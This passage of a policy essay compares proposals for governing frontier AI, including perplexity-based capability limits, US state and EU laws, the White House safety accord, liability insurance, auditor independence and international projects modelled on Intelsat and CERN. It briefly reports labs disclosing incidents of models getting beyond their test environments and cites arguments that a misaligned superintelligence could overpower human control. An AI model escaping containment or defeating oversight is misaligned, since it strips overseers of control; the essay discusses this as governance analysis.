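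Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. The essay argues that people might be unable to control even perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. It therefore calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the models.

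OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₙ*, its perplexity is (*p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*)^(−1/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

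This measure is precise and takes little compute, but it has serious problems as a basis for rules. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models much more capable. OpenAI also calculates its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

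Both essays make further progress depend on safeguards, and Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. OpenAI's aim is arguably stricter, since it would limit how far AI gets ahead of people even if the alignment work succeeded. But Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI wants labs to agree on standards among themselves. Altman and Brockman don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that ignored the standards.

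OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it didn't know whether other labs were following comparable standards. A shared standard would reduce that disadvantage only if the other labs kept to it, and the first lab to break it would gain the most. Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Even voluntary standards may need government help. In September he added that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

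### Who would write the rules?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks the regulator is the weak point of Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his objection that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects that labs with large legal teams would end up writing the rules meant to govern them, and that those rules would keep newcomers out.

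A high threshold addresses much of the worry about newcomers. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would pay nothing. The rules would still burden a company that had just crossed the threshold more than an established one. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $50 billion. This is a real advantage for the leaders, but a company that can train a frontier model can probably afford to comply.

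Incumbents can also use their influence to get weak rules, which seems the bigger danger for safety. In comments quoted by Common Dreams after Amodei's essay came out, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, said that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. If he is right, Anthropic lobbied against two measures its chief executive now recommends. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock proposes writing a strong bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

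Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, worry that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". They think regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval is bound to fail. This is a stronger objection than Le Pogam's, because an approval that means little could be worse than none. Investors and customers would worry less, and a careless company could point to its approval.

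Amodei's proposal has two protections against this. First, federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, so a lobby that had won in Washington would still have to win over legislatures in states such as California and New York. Second, a company that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, which would give it a reason to act on a danger it knew about but the regulator had missed. But liability does little about disasters that cost more than the company is worth.

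### What the law already requires

As of August 2026, three US states had laws requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Congress has passed nothing comparable. The state laws mainly require disclosure, and their penalties are small relative to the size of these companies.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

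New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The deal on the law that Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 gave large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Amodei also lists among the transparency laws Anthropic supported.

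The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, secure it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

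Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion could save $20 million by skipping tests it promised in its safety framework. A $1 million fine in California wouldn't change its decision, although bad publicity or a lawsuit might. In Europe, a fine of 3% of revenue could reach $1.5 billion, so the company would run the tests even if it saw only a 2% chance of paying the full amount.

Even so, the European rules fall short of what Amodei proposes. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but that doesn't stop an American company from using it at home to build a successor. Some of the duties are also unclear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the Act's definition of an incident fits AI systems better than the models they are built on, and that relying only on the definition's wording could defeat the purpose of the reporting duty.

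### Can regulators keep up?

AI companies move much faster than legislatures. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November 2026, Freedom Bunker reports, while an act of Congress can take years to pass. Lawfare notes that many bills treat AI as a static technology and may define it in ways that don't fit later models. Thresholds based on computing power have this problem because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computation. Anthropic's June proposal would have the government review its thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on capabilities.

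Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that early rules for poorly understood risks could be ill-conceived, but that waiting for the science to mature could take decades. He recommends that companies treat safety practices like early versions of a product, trying them out and continuing to revise them. For a law, that probably means Congress writes the duties and an agency updates the details, which gives the agency more discretion and companies more reason to lobby it.

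The agency's ability to do the work depends partly on how many staff it has. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticises a proposed framework in which a federal evaluation before release is mandatory, but the evaluator can't block the model and the company can launch it anyway if the evaluation runs late. Under that framework, the requirement is weak if the agency has too few staff to finish evaluations on time.

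Suppose five labs each release six models a year, and a thorough evaluation takes a team of ten people six weeks. The agency would need 180 team-weeks a year, or about four teams. At $500,000 per person, the 40 staff would cost $20 million, which is twice the current budget of the federal testing centre but small for the US government. If the agency could afford only two teams, about half the models would launch without a full evaluation.

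A company's incentives depend heavily on what happens when the agency is late in evaluating a model. If the company can launch anyway, it gains from an understaffed agency and might lobby to keep it that way. If it has to wait, it has a good reason to want a fast, well-funded regulator. Making the company wait seems much better for safety, but it would also let officials quietly block a model by never finishing the evaluation, so a court might need the power to order a decision.

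Regulators also know less than the companies they oversee, as Amodei acknowledges. Embedded evaluators and licensed testers would help, but building an industry of private testers takes time, and the testers might come to depend on the companies for business. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier labs.

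The Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using what Americans for Responsible Innovation called "unspecified criteria" in August. This may stop a dangerous model quickly in an emergency, but it gives companies little incentive to invest in safety. A company that doesn't know the standard can't work towards it, and may have a better chance of getting its model released if it stays on good terms with the White House.

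### Opening ownership to the world

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, companies would develop AGI within a government framework for responsible AI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom thinks today's arrangement already roughly resembles this. Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 brought it a little closer to that model.

Even rival states could invest, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% per country. Bostrom hopes this would make them less willing to race. If China owned 20% of the leading American company, it would receive a fifth of the dividends without winning the race. That could matter to a government that mainly wanted the wealth from AGI, but much less to one that feared American military power, since a minority shareholder couldn't stop the Pentagon from using the technology.

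Investors would accept this only if they trusted the host government not to take the company. Bostrom therefore wants the US to promise not to nationalise it, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also spread its data centres over several countries, which would make it harder for any one government to seize everything. He prefers property rights to a new institution because courts, investors and politicians already know how to defend them.

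The host government could still block unsafe products, halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards, and vet technical staff. The company could also refuse to build something. But protecting investors and regulating for safety can conflict. A two-year halt might wipe out most of the company's value, and shareholders would probably call that expropriation. Foreign governments with large stakes might take their side. For this arrangement to be safe, the promise to investors has to allow for a long and expensive pause, and investors need to know this before they buy.

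Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a US national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. In his national project, every American has an equal stake and everyone else has nothing. When a fraction *p* of people hold equal stakes and the rest hold none, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient for the national project is about 0.96.

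For open investment, he uses world share ownership, which has an estimated Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The figure for all wealth is about 0.89, and shares are more concentrated. In the US, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of wealth.

The comparison shows that public ownership by one country can exclude most of the world. But the gap is small and depends on the country acting alone. If countries with 10% of the world's population shared a project equally, its coefficient would be 0.90, the same as Bostrom's estimate for open investment. The coefficient also doesn't measure whether the owners are all in one country or spread around the world. Bostrom adds that open investment spreads ownership much more widely, for anyone who thinks that matters.

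None of this measures safety. Ownership affects safety investment only if the owners bear more of the harm and can make the company respond. Wide ownership could make owners bear more of the harm. In the earlier example, an accident had an expected cost of $100 million, of which the developer bore $10 million. Suppose another $40 million would fall on other listed companies. An index fund that owned the same small fraction of every company would count $50 million of damage, so it would want the developer to spend $20 million on testing, which the developer alone would not do. The fund would still not count harm to people who own no shares.

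The second part depends on votes, which Bostrom allows companies to distribute differently from profits. In his illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each and some founder shares have 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and the public held the other 99% as ordinary shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. They could then decide against the testing even if the index fund wanted it.

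## The case for leaving safety mainly to companies

A regulator with the power to block dangerous models can also block a model the President dislikes. Some writers therefore want the state to stay out of AI development almost entirely, whether as an owner or a licensor.

Adam Thierer makes this case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. His targets include Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies, and reported talks between Trump officials and companies such as OpenAI about equity stakes. He argues that all of these rest on the assumption that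 AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

Thierer does accept broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation, meaning laws that cover everyone whatever technology they use. A company that cheated people with AI would face ordinary fraud law, but no special agency would license its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that many foreseeable misuses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already crimes.

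### Why the state might make things worse

Thierer calls markets a discovery process, an idea economists often associate with Friedrich Hayek. Nobody yet knows which safety methods work best. One company might use a second model to monitor the first, while another limits what its agents can access. Rivals can then copy whatever works. A regulator usually knows less than the engineers do, and if it requires one method too early, it ends this experimentation.

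Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules about how developers train models may go out of date and miss dangerous systems, because what an AI system can do depends increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. They would still have the state regulate the large developers as businesses, much as American law treats financial firms and insurers.

Discovery through trial and error also works only if people can recover from the errors. Companies can learn a lot when an agent deletes a customer's files, but if a model helped to start a pandemic, any lessons would come far too late to prevent the harm.

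Competition gives companies a reason to make their products reliable, because a bank won't keep paying for an agent that sends money to the wrong account. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". He is largely right about failures like misdirected payments. Companies that cause accidents can also lose staff and end up in court. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack.

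Thierer also worries about speech and freedom. The same model can tutor a child, draft a newspaper article and help someone sue a government agency, so an official who controls the model has some influence over all three. He argues that even partial government ownership would cause trouble, because officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. These concerns are probably the strongest part of the case, because they hold even if companies are careless.

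Delaying an AI system can also do harm. If a system would save 10,000 lives a year, holding it back for six months means 5,000 people die who would have been saved. Nobody could name those people, and officials tend to get more blame for disasters they allowed than for benefits they postponed, which pushes them towards caution. But the same delay might lower the chance of an accident that kills a million people by one percentage point, which would save 10,000 lives in expectation. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large the risk is, which people disagree about.

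Advocates of open models, whose weights anyone can download, share Le Pogam's worry that heavy regulation would keep newcomers out. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that open-model developers and smaller rivals lack the safety teams and board committees that the biggest labs already have. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, takes a similar view of the labs' safety campaign. Outside researchers can also study open models directly, and a government can't cut off all the models' users by pressuring one company. But a developer who discovers a danger after publishing the weights can't take them back.

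### The White House Accord

The US government has adopted much of this position. President Trump said "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The same day, 29 September 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

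The accord has four commitments:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models don't hack into systems or use them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
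4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

The auditor assesses only whether the controls work as the company intended. A company could have excellent monitoring and still decide to release a dangerous model. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test methods and no duty to publish the results, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. It doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem, and it gives neither the auditor nor the committee explicit power to stop a release.

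Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investments in the US for security risks criticizes the accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the official argues that government lawyers would delete both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment phrased that way. The accord's closing lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), are firmer, stating that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it.

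The Biden administration obtained similar but more detailed promises in 2023. Companies intended those to last until regulations covered the same issues, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023). Trump's accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

On 3 December, representatives of the companies, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, met members of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). They set the accord's first deadlines. The table draws on the White House statement that CNA (2026) reports and on details from *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

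| Deadline | Milestone | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish an audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment in "critical areas"; produce roadmaps for cyber and biological risks | Which areas are critical |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | When the full safeguards must be working |
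| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it finds a failure |

AI Central claims that every signatory already had all four layers in September, which is hard to reconcile with a December deadline for hiring an auditor. If the claim is mostly true, though, the accord requires little that companies weren't already doing.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best defence of the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. It argues that because the promises are public, the FTC could punish a company that breaks them. It adds that courts in negligence cases could treat the four layers as normal good practice, perhaps even for companies that never signed. But it concedes that the courts would have to settle that first, so other companies might be slow to adopt the standard.

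The December deadlines make this defence somewhat stronger. A company's announcement that it has hired an auditor is clearly true or false, whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether its controls are "robust". However, the White House wrote only that companies "will aim" to hold the board committee meeting, which gives a company that misses the date an easy excuse.

The Cato Institute also warns that the accord does little to restrain the government. The accord doesn't specify whether a clean audit protects a company, or whether officials may punish one with export controls, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute calls this "ripe for abuse", citing Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. This is a problem for people who prefer voluntary rules because they fear political control, since a one-page promise from companies can't forbid officials to punish them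 for political reasons, something a well-written law could do.

### What customers can see

Customers can judge safety when a product fails often and they suffer the failures themselves. If a coding agent keeps deleting files, its users notice within days and can switch to another. Customers have much less evidence to judge by when the danger is rare.

Suppose a careful company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless one has a 1 in 100 chance. Their chances of getting through five years without one are 99.5% and 95% respectively, so after five quiet years customers would have almost no evidence about which company was more dangerous. If safety made the careful company's product slower or more expensive, many customers would buy from the careless one.

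Some accidents also happen before a model has any customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. Such incidents hurt a company's reputation only if outsiders hear about them, so a company that expects to lose business over them has a reason to disclose less.

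Defenders can reply that large customers have experts and bargaining power. A bank could refuse to buy a model without seeing its audit report, and other banks might then ask for the same. This could work well against dangers to the bank, but it would do less to protect everyone else, because a bank has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon.

### When the damage is larger than the company

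Even a company that expects lawsuits has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because a court can't make it pay more than it is worth. Victims also have to prove that the company was responsible, which may be difficult when an AI agent acted on its own.

Suppose a company has $20 billion, and its model has a 2 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster. Better monitoring would cost $50 million a year and halve that chance. Society would gain 0.001 × $200 billion, or $200 million a year, so the monitoring is worth buying. But even if the company were fully liable, the victims could never collect more than its $20 billion. The monitoring would therefore save the company only 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million a year, and the company would lose $30 million a year by buying it.

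If a company has assets *A* and could cause a larger loss *L*, a precaution that lowers the probability of that loss by *d* is worth *d × L* to society but only *d × A* to the company.

Liability does even less to encourage precautions that make a disaster smaller. If the company hadn't bought the monitoring, an emergency shutdown system that limited the damage to $100 billion would save society another $200 million a year (0.002 × $100 billion). It would save the company nothing, because the disaster would bankrupt it either way. In practice the victims might not even get $20 billion, since much of an AI company's value depends on expected future profits, and those expectations would probably collapse.

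The threat of lawsuits is weakest for companies with few assets, which include many of the small developers that critics of regulation want to protect. A start-up that publishes a powerful open model could go bankrupt over a fairly modest accident, so the threat of a much larger lawsuit wouldn't change its behaviour.

Insurance could fix much of this. An insurer responsible for the full $200 billion would charge at least $400 million a year without the monitoring and $200 million with it, so the company would spend $50 million on monitoring to get the lower premium. This approach should appeal to Thierer because no official would have to choose the technology.

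However, the company wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily. Without insurance, its own expected loss is only $40 million a year, and most of the $400 million would protect other people. Someone would have to make it buy the policy, as most US states make drivers buy insurance. This requirement would be a safety rule for AI companies, although a lighter one than licensing.

The policy wouldn't have to cover the whole disaster. If the insurer paid the first $50 billion and victims could then take the company's $20 billion, the monitoring would save the insurer and the company an expected 0.001 × $70 billion, or $70 million a year, which is more than the monitoring costs. The company would get the insurer's share of the saving through a lower premium. But this works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and check that the monitoring is real, and it has no record of past AI catastrophes to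 learn from.

### Who pays the auditor

Insurers, courts and large customers would all depend on auditors for information. Under the accord, a company can choose and pay its own auditor. The National Law Review says that such an auditor can still do useful work, but that people will believe it only if safeguards protect its independence. The Cato Institute sees this free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing.

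An auditor has some reason to be honest, since nobody will value its approval if it approves everything. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts, collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came out, but by then investors had already lost their money.

The pressure on AI auditors could be worse because there are few frontier developers. If one specialist firm audited all six signatories for equal fees, losing one client would cost it a sixth of its income. A big accounting firm has thousands of clients, so it risks less by upsetting one.

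An auditor is more likely to report bad news if the problem will probably come out anyway, or if the managers it criticises can't dismiss it. The board committee could protect the auditor from dismissal if the independent directors chose it and set its fee, but the accord doesn't give them that job. Even then, a founder who holds most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, could replace the directors. And an honest auditor may tell only the company, since nobody has to publish the report.

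The usual answer is better audit standards. These could list the tests that every auditor must run, forbid auditors from selling other services to the same client, and guarantee them multi-year contracts. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they could start on this without a new law. But the companies would be writing the rules for their own audits, and all six might prefer easy ones.

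Audits might work better if insurers hired the auditors. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster loses money when an auditor misses a danger, so it would want auditors to report dangers early. But few insurers would have that much at stake unless the law required AI companies to buy insurance against disasters.

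## The case for joint action by several governments

American insurers, auditors and regulators can do little about a careless laboratory in another country. An American national project would leave foreign governments out of decisions that could affect their citizens as much as Americans. Some writers therefore want several governments to act together, rather than have companies or a single state lead.

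Under joint control, the people in charge would count more of the harm from an accident. In the earlier example, an accident had an expected cost of $100 million, of which about $4.2 million would fall on Americans if losses were proportional to population. One proposal names nine founding countries, which have about 9% of the world's people and so would count about $9 million. A precaution costing $7 million would then be worth buying for them, but the $20 million round of testing still would not.

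The other main worry is that a country with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country, including its allies. If several governments share control, each has a reason to stop the others from taking over.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives the most concrete plan. MacAskill tentatively prefers an international project to the alternatives, but he expects many of the details to be wrong and doesn't plan to continue the research. He models the project on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

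The United States had the technology and money to build a satellite communications network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose a shared one, Intelsat, mainly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, but also because it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private system serving only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to work with other nations, and in 1964 the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and in return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technology. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

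Each country's share of the votes depended on its international telephone traffic, which gave the US 60.1%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the US needed another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. A united Europe could therefore delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

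Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, and the Soviet rival that followed in 1971 stayed small. Intelsat's history is good evidence that the US will share control of a valuable technology when it sees a political benefit, but much weaker evidence about safety. Its members never had to give up a profitable satellite because it might kill people in other countries.

Under MacAskill's proposal, the founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others matter to the supply of advanced chips. The US would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to companies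 and other countries, but the companies would get no votes.

Members would pay in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the paying members also covered the 10% reserved for countries in good standing, the US would owe about $578 billion for such a run.

The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Half its data centres would be in the US and the rest in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Members would also agree not to train models using more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project unless the project approved the training and could check that the model wouldn't learn to automate AI research.

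### Who could block a dangerous step?

Suppose the project has trained a model that might help people design biological weapons, and some members want to deploy it. Under MacAskill's rules, deployment is a major decision, so it needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

The US could block deployment alone, because the other members have at most 48% of the votes, but Germany would need other members to oppose it too. If the eight founders other than the US split their 15% equally, each has just under 1.9%. All nine founders together have 67%, which is barely enough to approve deployment, and without Germany they have 65.1%, which is not enough. Germany could therefore block deployment if every non-founding member also opposed it. But if non-founding members with 2% of the votes supported deployment, it would go ahead over Germany's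 objection. Without the US, the founders can be sure of blocking deployment only if four of them object, since that leaves five in favour.

This calculation assumes that every share carries a vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares carried no votes, the US would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds threshold by itself, and only the requirement for six founders would restrain it. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that requirement, so under its wording the US could in that case deploy the model even if every other member objected.

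Training is easier to approve than deployment. MacAskill's lists of major decisions don't include starting a training run, so a simple majority would be enough, and the US has one. The other members would have some influence because the responsible scaling policy, a set of safety rules for building more capable models, needs two thirds of the votes. But they couldn't outvote the US to stop a run that the policy allowed.

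The kill switches could matter more than the votes. If any founding government can use one alone, even New Zealand can stop the project. This protects against a reckless majority, but it also lets a single government threaten to shut the project down to get what it wants. The US might be able to disable the switches in data centres on its own territory.

### An allied partnership and a European laboratory

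In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and private companies, which would train its models at heavily protected sites. The partnership would start with a pilot project, increase investment if the pilot went well, and then absorb the remaining frontier projects. The partners would seek agreements with adversaries only after that.

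Belfield also proposes other institutions to work alongside the project. National regulators would assess large training runs, and might eventually have to approve them in advance. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check that each country regulated its developers properly. A country that failed the check could not import advanced chips and would lose the means to train frontier models, which could restrain a careless government more effectively than a fine.

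CERN is a more equal model. Each member state has one vote and pays according to its national income. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a similar laboratory for AI, starting with EU and closely associated European countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada. One expert board would advise on whether the work still served the laboratory's mission, and another on scaling and deployment, but member countries would keep final control. The think tank suggests setting it up as an EU Joint Undertaking, the legal form Europe already uses to share the cost of supercomputers.

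International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. That would buy a serious research laboratory, but it is a few per cent of the cost of the trillion-dollar training run that MacAskill expects. The laboratory would make trustworthy AI its main scientific goal and try several approaches at once. This scientific focus suits the CERN model, since Chatham House notes that CERN has focused on fundamental science and not on developing technical standards. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary by a supporter of the idea, argues that CERN works partly because it brings talent, money and equipment together in one place, and that the Commission's current AI plans fall far short of this.

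| Design | Who owns it | Who votes | Who pays | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries and private investors | Member countries, with 52% for the US | Members and other investors, by share | The US or four founders can block deployment; founders have kill switches |
| Allied partnership | Governments and companies | The US leads, with allies and companies as partners | Governments and companies | Regulators, and countries that control chip supplies |
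| CERN for AI | A joint public body | Member countries, advised by two boards | Mostly taxpayers in member countries | Member countries |

A European laboratory could produce safety research that everyone uses, but it wouldn't stop American or Chinese companies from racing. MacAskill and Belfield both want to bring frontier training into one project, so their designs could remove much more of the competition. Those designs also depend far more on American consent.

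### Making it worthwhile to stay out of the race

Sharing the gains of a joint project gives member countries less reason to build their own AGI. Japan, for example, would receive dividends and have a say in the project, whereas a Japanese project would probably lose to the American one. MacAskill thinks the US would also benefit from allied money, researchers and chips. Allies could threaten to withhold equipment. Belfield points out that for many steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, while sensitive nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

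Non-members in good standing would get a share of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

The profit share is small, however. Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified, China, with about 17% of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9% of the profits. On profits of $1 trillion a year, that is $9 billion, or about $6 per person. This is unlikely to persuade a government that thinks it could win the race. The main incentives would have to be access to AI trade and a credible promise of sovereignty.

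MacAskill also proposes funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, because he thinks a project far ahead of its rivals could stop for months at a dangerous point without losing its lead. Accepting earlier AGI makes sense only if the project's leaders do stop, and the US could outvote everyone else on most decisions.

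### Halting development altogether

Others want governments to cooperate on stopping AGI rather than building it. In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The US and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI.

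These limits are very strict. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the treaty would forbid a training run one twentieth that size. MacAskill's threshold is a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

MIRI rejects every kind of developer because it thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data and can't reliably tell what goals the trained systems will have. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals can defeat any human opposition, it makes little difference whether a company, the Pentagon or nine democracies built it. A careful coalition might take more precautions, but if they failed and everyone died, it would have no chance to learn from the failure.

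Whether a government would agree depends heavily on how likely it thinks such a disaster is. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, a lasting halt at 0 and a disaster at −1,000. Building superintelligence then has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, where *p* is the probability of disaster. This is positive when *p* is below about 9%. A government that put the risk at 2% would want to build, while one that put it at 20% would prefer the halt. Even the second government might keep building if it expected its rival to break the treaty.

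Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) outlines a much shorter pause, in which the US would stop frontier development for one month once AI reached certain capabilities, and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time to draft treaties, given that the Intelsat countries took two years to sign an interim agreement about satellites. The pause would be more useful if governments had already negotiated most of the text.

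A halt has some support in Congress. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Delay, leaks, China and enforcement

AI companies could reach AGI while diplomats were still negotiating. MacAskill would start with a small group of governments and settle the permanent terms later, as Intelsat did. Intelsat's permanent agreement of 1973 took management away from COMSAT and capped the American vote at 40%. MacAskill would allow up to five years after AGI for settling the permanent terms, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. By then, whoever controlled the technology might be too powerful for the others to bargain with, so the temporary rules could matter most.

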